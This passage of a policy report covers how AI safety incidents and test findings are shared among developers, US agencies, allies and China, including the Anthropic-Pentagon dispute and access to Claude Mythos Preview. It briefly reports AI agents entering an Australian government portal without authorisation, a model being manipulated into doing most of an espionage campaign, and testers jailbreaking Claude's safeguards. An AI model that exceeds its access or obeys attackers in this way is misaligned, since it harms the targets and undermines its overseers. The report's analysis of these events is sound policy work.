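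The House bill would add a definition of AI to the Act and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. That may settle some doubts about cyber threats, but a biological test result still wouldn't count as a cyber threat indicator. Congress would have to protect such results explicitly, in this bill or another law.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Fear of the government may discourage a company from sharing information more than fear of hackers or journalists does. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most prominent reason for that fear. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but the company objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws on 3 March 2026. The designations allowed the Pentagon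 to keep Anthropic's products out of its contractors' work.

Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California ruled against one and called it "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (Steptoe, 2026) explains that the appeals court held that the law behind the second designation, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, did not require a bad motive, and did not dispute that the law behind the first did.

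Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force until the court agrees to a rehearing.

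The dispute began over a contract, so it doesn't show that officials punish companies for reporting safety problems. But some of the evidence that persuaded the appeals court was the kind of information a developer might report. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer that is critical of the ruling, adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The court also relied on Anthropic's ability to update its models. A developer may therefore worry that telling the government its model sometimes behaves unpredictably could provide evidence for excluding the company.

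The Pentagon also made a serious argument that officers need to know a tool will work during an operation, and the court found it reasonable to fear loss of life if Claude refused. Any buyer may choose a different supplier for that reason. Seventeen former national security officials nevertheless told the court that the designation was a pretext, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced it four days before making the formal determination. They also warned that developers would adopt fewer safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

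### The consumer protection inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is also investigating AI developers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened the inquiry in summer 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas (legal demands for evidence). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the subpoenas cover documents about security incidents and safeguards, and some marketing and privacy materials. Keith's (2026) *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* notes that by 1 October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

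There is no public evidence that the FTC has used a confidential report a company gave to another agency. The FTC could have learned of several incidents from the companies' own announcements. It also has a legitimate reason to ask for the documents, since a company that advertises its product as safe while hiding evidence that it isn't may be deceiving its customers.

Giving the information to a private body would not necessarily keep it from the FTC. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a blog post relaying CBS News, says the agency also planned to request information from METR, one of the outside organisations that test OpenAI's models. If the account is right, a developer that opens its records to a private evaluator gives enforcement agencies another place to look for them.

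### CAISSI's independence

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has no power to fine developers, which makes it a natural place to send sensitive reports. But the Associated Press reported on 8 November that the White House was gaining influence over it. Two former officials said anonymously that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. The centre has been silent since the summer, which has done little to ease their concern.

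The centre also lacks a permanent director and is short of money. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also acting director. The centre's budget of $10 million a year has to pay for testing models from some of the world's richest companies. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer sees its weakness as a problem.

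Some people argue, with some reason, that closeness to the White House would give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. CISA still had no access to Mythos Preview two weeks after Anthropic announced it, and an office with the president's backing could probably have resolved the question of access faster. Findings that reach the president's advisers directly are also less likely to go unread. But the extra funding is so far only hoped for, and it would not reassure a developer that feared political use of its test results.

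The membership of the president's new Super Intelligence Force makes that fear more reasonable. It includes Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the Pentagon, which is fighting Anthropic in court. Engadget reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is part of the White House's AI task force, apparently the same body. This doesn't show that anyone has passed on a confidential report, but a developer that sends one to CAISSI can't easily tell whether it will stay with the testers or reach an agency that is suing, investigating or buying from the company.

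### Use limits and a separate recipient

A use limit like the one in the 2015 Act would partly address the companies' fear. It could prevent the FTC from relying on a developer's report to CAISI, but the FTC could still subpoena the developer's own records of the same incident. That is sensible, because otherwise a company could prevent any damaging document from being used against it by attaching it to a report.

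The limit would have to cover more than regulation. The Pentagon acted as a buyer, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls, so a rule aimed only at regulators might have left both free to act. Even a broader rule would not have settled the Pentagon dispute, since much of the evidence came from the Pentagon's own dealings with Anthropic.

Export controls raise a harder problem because officials must be able to act when a report reveals an immediate danger. A law could let them contain the danger but forbid them to punish the company for reporting it. However, an order to suspend a model can both contain the danger and punish the company, as Anthropic found in June when it had to cut off every customer. Requiring officials to explain the danger to a judge soon after the order would give the company some protection without delaying the order.

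Sending reports to a separate office would help only if the law kept that office separate. CAISI has no enforcement powers, but the White House can tell it what to do. CISA has long handled voluntary cyber warnings, but CIRCIA will let it issue subpoenas. Developers would have more reason to trust an office if the law barred it from passing identifiable reports to enforcement or purchasing officials except in an emergency.

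### Illustration (c): what enforcement gives up

A hypothetical example illustrates how much enforcement would lose if reports were protected. Suppose AI developers have 100 incidents a year and the authorities discover a quarter of the incidents that companies don't report. If reports are not protected, companies report 20 incidents. The authorities discover 20 of the other 80, so they know about 40 and can penalise companies for any of them.

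Now suppose that a use limit persuades companies to report 60 incidents. The authorities discover ten of the other 40, so they know of 70. If they also independently discover a quarter of the reported incidents, which is 15, they can bring cases for 25 incidents. With the limit, the government therefore learns of 30 more incidents but can penalise 15 fewer.

Full immunity for every reported incident would prevent more cases than the use limit. The authorities could bring cases only over the ten unreported incidents they discovered, even if they had other evidence about the reported ones. The use limit is better unless full immunity produces many more reports.

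The calculation treats all incidents as equally serious. Losing 15 cases over harmless escapes would matter little, but losing one over a deadly attack could leave the victims' families without justice. A use limit should therefore not cover deliberate wrongdoing or false reports, and victims should keep their right to sue using other evidence. Investigators would also need to record the source of each piece of evidence, because a company's lawyers would argue that every case began with its protected report.

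## Whether warnings reach other agencies and the operators at risk

After an agency receives a warning, it still has to get the necessary details to someone who can act on them in time. For example, if a testing centre learns that a model can break into hospital networks, the hospitals are no safer until their staff know what to change.

Warnings can be lost or delayed each time one organisation passes them to another. Suppose a warning goes from a developer to a testing centre, then to CISA, then to an industry's sharing centre and finally to a hospital. If each of the four handovers succeeds 80% of the time, the hospital receives only 41% of the warnings. If each takes three days, those warnings take 12 days to arrive. Removing one handover would raise the share to 51% and save three days.

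### Between agencies

The US government's AI testing centre works with other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members in November 2024 included the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They jointly develop tests and carry out risk assessments.

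The taskforce gives the testing centre access to expertise it lacks. For example, a nuclear weapons laboratory can judge whether a model's answer about a warhead is correct, which few people at the Commerce Department could do.

Staff from other agencies may take part in the centre's tests of developers' models, but NIST doesn't say whether they see all the results for a model or only those of the tests they join. It also doesn't explain how findings get back to these staff members' own agencies, or whether those agencies may use the findings to warn anyone.

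The handling of Claude Mythos Preview gives some reason to doubt whether warnings reach other agencies. CISA was a founding member of the TRAINS taskforce, whose chair was reportedly testing the model in April 2026, yet CISA had no access to it. CISA may have received some of the results, but its membership evidently didn't entitle it to use the model.

Agencies that oversee one industry depend heavily on links like this. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, and the Environmental Protection Agency works with water companies on security. These agencies know which operators to contact and can sometimes order them to act, but testing frontier models isn't their job. Neither agency was a founding member of TRAINS, and neither was the Treasury, which deals with banks.

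Classification adds further steps to sharing a warning. In June, NSA analysts were testing Mythos in classified settings, according to a New York Times report cited in Reuters' *US Cybersecurity Agency Uses Anthropic AI Model To Audit Government Software*. A water official who wanted to read a classified result would need a security clearance, an approved reason to see it and usually a secure room to read it in. Classified networks are kept separate from ordinary email, so the official couldn't simply forward the result to a water company. Someone with the authority to release it would first have to approve an unclassified version.

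Intelligence agencies have a partial solution called a tearline, a passage in a classified report that people without clearance may read. Officials might use one to tell water companies to disconnect a certain make of controller from the internet, without revealing which foreign group is trying to attack it. Testers should write this passage at the same time as the classified report. Otherwise, water companies may have to wait while officials argue over the wording.

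### A council that met in private

For almost two decades, the government had a forum where it could talk confidentially with infrastructure companies. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), created in 2006, brought the FBI, CISA and intelligence agencies together with the owners of water, power, internet and telecommunications systems, according to CyberScoop. Federal advisory committees normally have to announce their meetings and admit the public. CIPAC was exempt, so a power company could describe a weakness without revealing it to potential attackers.

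The Biden administration renewed the council's charter in November 2024, according to CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024). The Trump administration abolished the council in March 2025 and did not replace it until 1 July 2026. Mythos Preview appeared during this 16-month gap, when operators in many industries had lost their usual place to discuss such a threat privately with the government.

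The replacement is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four types of council, one each for single sectors (such as water), threats that affect several sectors, industries that don't fit the existing sectors, and particular regions. The framework will last for two years unless the homeland security secretary extends it.

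The new design has some advantages for AI. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official who later became the agency's acting director, told Cybersecurity Dive in February that the old council's charter did not explicitly focus on cybersecurity. He also said the new framework would let CISA set up working groups on particular topics. One such group could bring AI developers together with hospitals and power companies, which rarely belong to the same industry bodies.

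Companies may still hesitate to speak freely. In February the Washington think tank FDD (2026) warned that companies had received no confirmation that CIPAC's replacement would offer the same legal protections. AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure* describes ANCHOR-CI as based on private discussions, which suggests that at least the meetings will be closed. But the councils' formal role is to advise the Department of Homeland Security, so operators will still need a faster way to receive urgent warnings.

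### The planned centre for AI threats

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It would be the first such centre for a technology instead of an industry. AI companies could use it to share threat information with each other and the government, which would then alert businesses and infrastructure operators.

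On 3 February 2026, Andersen said that a "pre-decisional memo" was still moving through the government and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. This appears to be the latest public statement on the center's progress. Andersen also said officials were considering several options and looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership, so they had evidently not settled the center's basic design.

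Part of the difficulty is that other centres already do some of the work, as the IT-ISAC argues. Andersen said the government did not want to create something too similar to existing private bodies, but he also worried that a badly designed centre would lead the industry to create a parallel group of its own.

The work of FS-ISAC, the financial industry's sharing centre, supports the case for using existing bodies. It issued an advisory on AI-enabled attacks in April 2026, the same month as Anthropic's announcement. Its *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* later added lessons from member institutions that had access to frontier models. The centre didn't have to wait for the government's memo and could turn what large banks had learned into advice for the whole industry.

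But it could do this only because some of its members had access to the models. The power, water and healthcare industries were poorly represented in the first group to receive Mythos Preview, so their centres probably had less first-hand experience to pass on. An AI-ISAC could help by giving every industry's centre a way to reach the developers. A small liaison office might do this just as well, without recruiting members or sending out another set of general warnings.

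### Sending a report to CISA

Companies can already follow a procedure to warn the government about an attack on an AI system. In January 2025, CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership of agencies and companies. CISA describes it as a guide to voluntarily sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. The playbook also covers legal protections and what CISA does with the information it receives.

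To be useful, a submission to CISA has to explain what happened, which systems it affected and how others could recognise the same attack. For example, a company whose AI assistant had leaked customers' emails would need to identify the product, describe the hidden instructions that caused the leak and say whether it had found a fix.

The sender can limit how widely CISA shares the report by using the Traffic Light Protocol, a system of colour labels common in cybersecurity. Red restricts the information to the individuals who receive it. Amber allows them to share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, green allows sharing within their wider community, and clear allows publication. Compliance depends mainly on trust, because the labels have no legal force of their own.

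A strict label may protect the sender but keep a warning from others at risk. If a developer marks its only report red, CISA can learn about a danger to hospitals but not be free to tell them. The developer could avoid this by sending a full report marked red and a short warning marked green.

Since summer 2026, CISA has had another way to handle software flaws that AI finds. The White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July, as the executive order of 2 June required. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a joint project of the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Government and industry engineers are supposed to confirm flaws, decide which are most urgent and help fix them. They also aim to stop organisations from scanning for the same flaw.

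According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle first checks each report and removes duplicates. If a report meets CISA's standards for disclosure, Gold Eagle opens a case in VINCE, an existing platform for coordinating the release of information about flaws. The information is then meant to go to software companies, agencies and infrastructure operators.

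This scheme is the closest the government has come to a working delivery system, but it covers only software flaws. A finding that a model could help make a pathogen would need another route. The White House declined to name the participating companies, so outsiders can't tell whether small hospitals or water companies are well represented. Mondaq's legal analysis, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, advises companies to look at how the scheme handles liability and confidentiality when deciding whether to join.

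### Who heard about Claude Mythos Preview, and when

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, CIPAC no longer existed, the AI-ISAC existed only as a memo and Gold Eagle had not been set up. The table shows how the news and the model spread without them. It draws on Anthropic's announcements and on reporting by Bloomberg Government, Axios and Reuters, including ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*.

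| Recipient | Warning or briefing | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Unknown | By 19 April |
| CAISI | From Anthropic, by mid-April | Reportedly by 21 April |
| CISA | From Anthropic, by mid-April | Not by 21 April; using it by July |
| JPMorganChase | From Anthropic, as a launch partner | 7 April |
| Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley | From the Treasury and Federal Reserve, 7 April | By May |
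| Wells Fargo | From the Treasury and Federal Reserve, 7 April | Unknown |
| Smaller American banks | From FS-ISAC, in April | Mostly none; partners could share findings from mid-May |
| Power, water and healthcare organisations | Varied | Few at first; Anthropic announced more places on 2 June |

CISA was therefore among the first agencies to hear about the model, but others got to use it earlier. The NSA had the model while the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Treasury was apparently still negotiating access two weeks after it warned the banks.

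Nobody has publicly explained why CISA had to wait. A staff shortage is one possible reason. Axios reports that the agency had lost more than a third of its workforce and that President Trump had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million. Its acting director told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like".

By July, CISA was using Mythos to search government software for flaws, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. Two of them said it had already found many. These searches protect federal systems, but infrastructure operators benefit only if CISA tells them about flaws in software they also use.

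CISA's position remained weak in the autumn. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported on 2 November that the White House's new AI task force did not include CISA. Experts told Geller that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. In August, a report had urged the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). Developers would then know which agency to call, though the designation would not replace the staff CISA has lost.

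State officials had to rely partly on public information. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from the California cybersecurity centre Cal-CSIC, cited "open-source reporting" that three people had gained unauthorised access to the model. It also gave 14 April as the date of the model's release to selected partners, a week after the actual date. The mistake was harmless, but it shows how easily details change when an agency has to piece together a warning from public sources.

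### What Anthropic did and what governments did

Anthropic gave defenders a working tool, which a government warning could not provide. It also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. By June its roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That is the company's own count of its programme's results, but some partners have published theirs. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with an update on 21 April, two weeks after the announcement.

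That update protected everyone who installed it, including people who had never heard of Mythos. Fixing widely used software at its source can therefore protect people more efficiently than thousands of separate warnings. This reasoning also fits Anthropic's choice of the 150 or so organisations it added in June. The company estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

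However, a local hospital would rarely meet that standard, and access to the model might not help it much. A senior manager at the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike said his team spent a weekend working out how to use the model before they looked for any flaws. A small water company without security specialists needs someone to tell it what to install and when.

For the first five weeks, the programme's confidentiality terms made it harder for large organisations to warn others. Congressman Josh Gottheimer complained that a hospital with access could not warn smaller hospitals that used similar software. In a letter published in his office's *RELEASE* (2026), he blamed a non-disclosure agreement that Anthropic had required. Anthropic replied that there had never been a specific agreement of that kind and that partners themselves had asked for the confidentiality terms (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic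 to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*).

The partners had good reason to ask for confidentiality, because a list of a bank's unrepaired flaws would be very useful to a thief. But the terms seem to have restricted more than that risk justified. In mid-May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could share findings with other companies, regulators, agencies and the public if they followed the usual rules for responsible disclosure. Anthropic could have let partners warn others about flaws in shared software from the start, while keeping details of each partner's own network secret.

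Governments reached organisations that Anthropic had not selected. Of the banks the Treasury called in on 7 April, only JPMorgan was a named launch partner, and its chief executive was the only one who couldn't attend. Three days later, the Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks to discuss the same risk.

On 15 May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury published a statement telling financial firms to take "active steps" against the risks from frontier models. It listed five areas to work on, including finding flaws, managing suppliers and recovering from attacks. The statement created no new rules, but every firm could read it. The banks in Washington had come away without a written record, and no American financial regulator had published anything comparable by then, according to American Banker.

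The British warning did not include access to the model. British intelligence officials had access through UK AISI in April, but at the end of May the Bank of England's governor said British banks had still not worked out their own access, according to GARP (2026), a risk managers' association. A government can therefore have the tool it needs to understand a danger while the companies it is warning cannot get that tool.

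Government action also interrupted defenders' work when the export control order of 12 June led Anthropic to suspend its newest models for all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the commerce secretary and the national cyber director in response. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the restriction left companies less time to prepare before attackers could make full use of frontier AI. The government lifted the restriction within weeks.

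Events in the spring of 2026 suggest a sensible division of work between developers and regulators. A developer can quickly give the maintainers of important software access to its model without needing an agency's permission. Regulators are better placed to tell every bank or hospital to install the resulting patches. Small operators needed help from both but were the least likely to get early help from either.

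### Intelligence for developers

Developers sometimes need warnings from the government too. A spy agency may learn that a foreign state plans to steal a company's model weights long before the company notices anything suspicious. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the government should share this intelligence and its experience of protecting secret facilities. CSET considers leading American models vulnerable to theft by China and warns that protecting them against a state could take years.

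CSET also sees a use for intelligence in safety testing. CAISI and the national laboratories can use classified data to check whether a model gives accurate help with chemical or biological weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, already evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. In these cases the developer can learn that its model is dangerous without seeing the classified information behind that finding.

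Agencies can't share everything they know, because a warning may reveal how they got the information. If a developer acts on a warning and blocks the server a foreign group planned to use, the group may realise that someone is reading its messages. The agency could then lose a source that would have warned it of later attacks. CSET accepts this limit but points out that agencies can still share good security practice, which reveals no source.

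An agency can often warn a developer without revealing its source, for example by sending only a list of suspicious internet addresses. But the developer then has less reason to believe the warning and may not know how urgently to act. Giving a few of the developer's employees security clearances helps, provided they can tell their colleagues what to fix. A security chief who knows about a planned theft but can't explain it to the engineers may struggle to get them to reorganise their work in time.

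Developers also see things that intelligence agencies may miss. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model into carrying out 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign. CNAS notes that the company's own monitoring detected the attack. Anthropic could examine the attackers' instructions directly because they were given to its model.

CNAS treats the episode as a reason for more sharing between AI companies and the government. The episode is good evidence for sending developers' reports to agencies, which can compare the attackers' methods with other operations and warn possible victims. It is weaker evidence for CSET's proposal to give developers intelligence, since Anthropic found the campaign through its own monitoring and nobody has shown publicly that an agency could have warned it sooner. The case for that proposal is stronger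 for the theft of model weights, because the attacker tries to stay out of the company's records.

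## Whether allied and rival governments can share

Most frontier developers are American, but their models can do harm anywhere. OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government portal and used a German website as a message board. A government preparing for such events needs information from a company in another country, and often from that country's government too.

### The case for and against sharing with allies

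Allied testers can find things that American testers miss, and the British institute has far more money to look for them than its American counterpart. In September 2025 OpenAI described what each had found in its products. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. An intruder who combined them with a hijacking attack could have controlled the systems the agent was using. UK AISI had sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. These findings show that the two institutes can divide the work, but they don't prove that either would have missed what the other found, because the two were examining different things.

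However, each additional recipient can leak the information. Early access also has strategic value, because a government that gets a strong hacking model a month before others can repair its own networks first or look for ways into other people's. British intelligence officials had access to Claude Mythos Preview through UK AISI, so a developer that gives a model to a friendly testing institute may also be giving it to a foreign intelligence service.

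### Illustration (d): how many testers

Suppose each testing agency finds 70% of a model's serious flaws, independently of the others. Suppose also that the developer and every agency hold a copy of all the results, and that thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing any one copy.

| Agencies testing the model | Flaws found | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 9.8% |
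| 2 | 91% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 18.5% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 43.1% |

The second agency adds 21 percentage points to the share of flaws found, and the third adds only about six. Each also adds more than four points to the risk of theft. On these invented numbers, a government should share detailed results with one or two capable allies and much less with everyone else.

Real agencies use similar tests and miss some of the same flaws, so the second agency would probably add fewer than 21 points. The risk may also be smaller, because a foreign tester can often use a model on the developer's own servers. A thief who broke into the tester's systems would then find the test results but not the model weights.

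### What American and British testers did together

In April 2024 the American and British governments signed a memorandum in which their AI safety institutes agreed to share information about models' abilities and risks, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test. That autumn, Anthropic let both institutes test an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it on 22 October.

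Anthropic took part voluntarily. When the US AI Safety Institute announced its agreement with the company, it said it would give feedback in collaboration with its British counterpart. The US institute therefore didn't have to share Anthropic's secrets with a foreign government without the company's knowledge. Both institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published a joint report in November.

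American and British testers examined Claude's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards. For hacking, the Americans used public challenges in which a model must break into a mock computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Claude solved 32.5% of them, and the best other model solved 35%. The British added challenges they had written and kept private. At the level they called "cybersecurity apprentice", Claude solved 36% and the best other model solved 29%.

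On its own, the American result might have suggested that the new model was no better at hacking than existing ones. The British result suggested that it might be slightly better. Both gaps were small, so neither ranking is certain, but the British result gave officials a reason not to rely on the American one alone.

Both teams used public jailbreaks, and the British team also tried private ones. Both could usually get round the version of the safeguards they tested, so Anthropic could not easily blame that finding on one team's methods.

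The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows that the partnership survived a change of government in both countries. But the assessment required less trust, because Kimi K3 came from a Chinese company and the institutes had no American developer's secrets to protect.

### The request to test in America first

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models before UK AISI does. Its sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The official called this existing policy, but UK AISI had tested Fable and GPT-6 Astra before their release, so either US agencies had tested those models first or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

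Anthropic declined to comment on the story. When it announced Mythos 5.1, which it had not given to the British, it had said it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible. That statement appears in enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

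British officials played the matter down and said the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies. The timing was awkward for them because, as Business Standard reports, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations proposing a leading role for the institute in AI safety.

The administration then seems to have changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that it had dropped the request and that developers could again give models to the British before release. According to a Reuters account of the story, carried by the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The Telegraph's report is consistent with the British AI minister's announcement in October that the institute was testing the latest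 generation of models.

The case for letting American agencies go first is reasonable. If a new model can break into government networks, the government will want to repair them before more people get the model, and a review of up to 30 days is fairly short. But keeping British testers waiting also delays repairs in the United States. American and British hospitals run much of the same software, so if British testers find a flaw in it, the maintainer can fix it for both countries.

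Nobody has reported that the White House cited any law when it made the request. According to enikos.gr, the companies had to either withhold models from UK AISI or risk displeasing the White House. After the June export control order, neither company could assume it could refuse without consequences. The institute's access had always depended on American tolerance as well as on its agreements with the developers.

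The reported reversal restores that tolerance, but another official could withdraw it just as quickly. A written agreement between the two governments on the order of testing would be somewhat harder to abandon, and developers would then know they could help the British without offending Washington.

### What the international network exchanges

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. In December 2025 the network, with the same ten members, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

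The network's members mainly exchange testing methods. In an exercise led by Singapore, they used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to test two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered five areas, among them privacy, violent crime and jailbreaks. The models' safeguards varied in strength between languages, and so did the reliability of using another AI model to grade the answers. Testing only in English would have missed both problems. A later exercise examined whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyber attacks.

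Open-weight models suit this work because no member needs a developer's permission or has to trust nine others with a secret. The network's published work doesn't include incident reports, confidential results or tests of unreleased models. A member that wants those has to make its own arrangement with a developer or another government. Australia, for example, is a member but learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI's email.

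The shared methods are still useful to countries with small institutes. Kenya can use them to test a model already on sale there, in a language an American institute might never have tried. But it can't use them to find out what the next model will be able to do.

### The incident channel between the United States and China

China and the United States have agreed to a channel for warnings about AI incidents, which requires much less trust than testing a model together. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before Xi's return visit in September, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

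At the end of that visit, both governments announced that they would set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology, and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical. The American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text refers to AI. They also differ on whether the next exchange will take place "by November 2026" (American) or "in November 2026" (Chinese). China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but did not adopt it.

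*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

It isn't clear whether the exchange due by November took place. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare good practice in testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised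 more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Trump said he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed what these would be (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). No public account seems to describe a separate session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing practices or a working incident channel. The governments met their deadline only if the leaders' conversation counts as the exchange.

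### When to send a warning

The channel's main purpose would be to stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese power company during a test. China might see the intrusion before the American company does and conclude that the US government ordered it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the researcher Christopher LaRoche described this danger in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

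Specialists disagree about how serious an incident should be before it triggers a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo suggests one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the US or China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

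Chan's threshold might trigger a report too late to prevent a misunderstanding, because the victim can detect an intrusion before it causes any harm. Triolo's might produce too many warnings, given that OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about incidents. A sensible compromise would be for governments to report any unauthorised access to the other country's government, military or critical infrastructure, whether or not it did damage.

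*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, would limit the channel to shared dangers such as malfunctions, loss of control and misuse by criminals. It would leave clearly hostile acts attributed to a state to be handled elsewhere. That seems right once the facts are known, but in the first hours, when officials would need the channel most, they may not know whether an intrusion was hostile.

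The channel also has to work when relations are bad. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular, narrowly focused meetings, drawing on an agreement under which American and Chinese officers have discussed encounters at sea since 1998. But China cancelled the officers' meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. Routine test messages between technical staff might be easier to continue during a dispute, but either side could still refuse to answer.

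Neither government can pass on a warning it hasn't received. Triolo says both would first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to the Reuters account of the British testing dispute. But companies can't report an incident until they notice it, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach.

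### What a warning could contain

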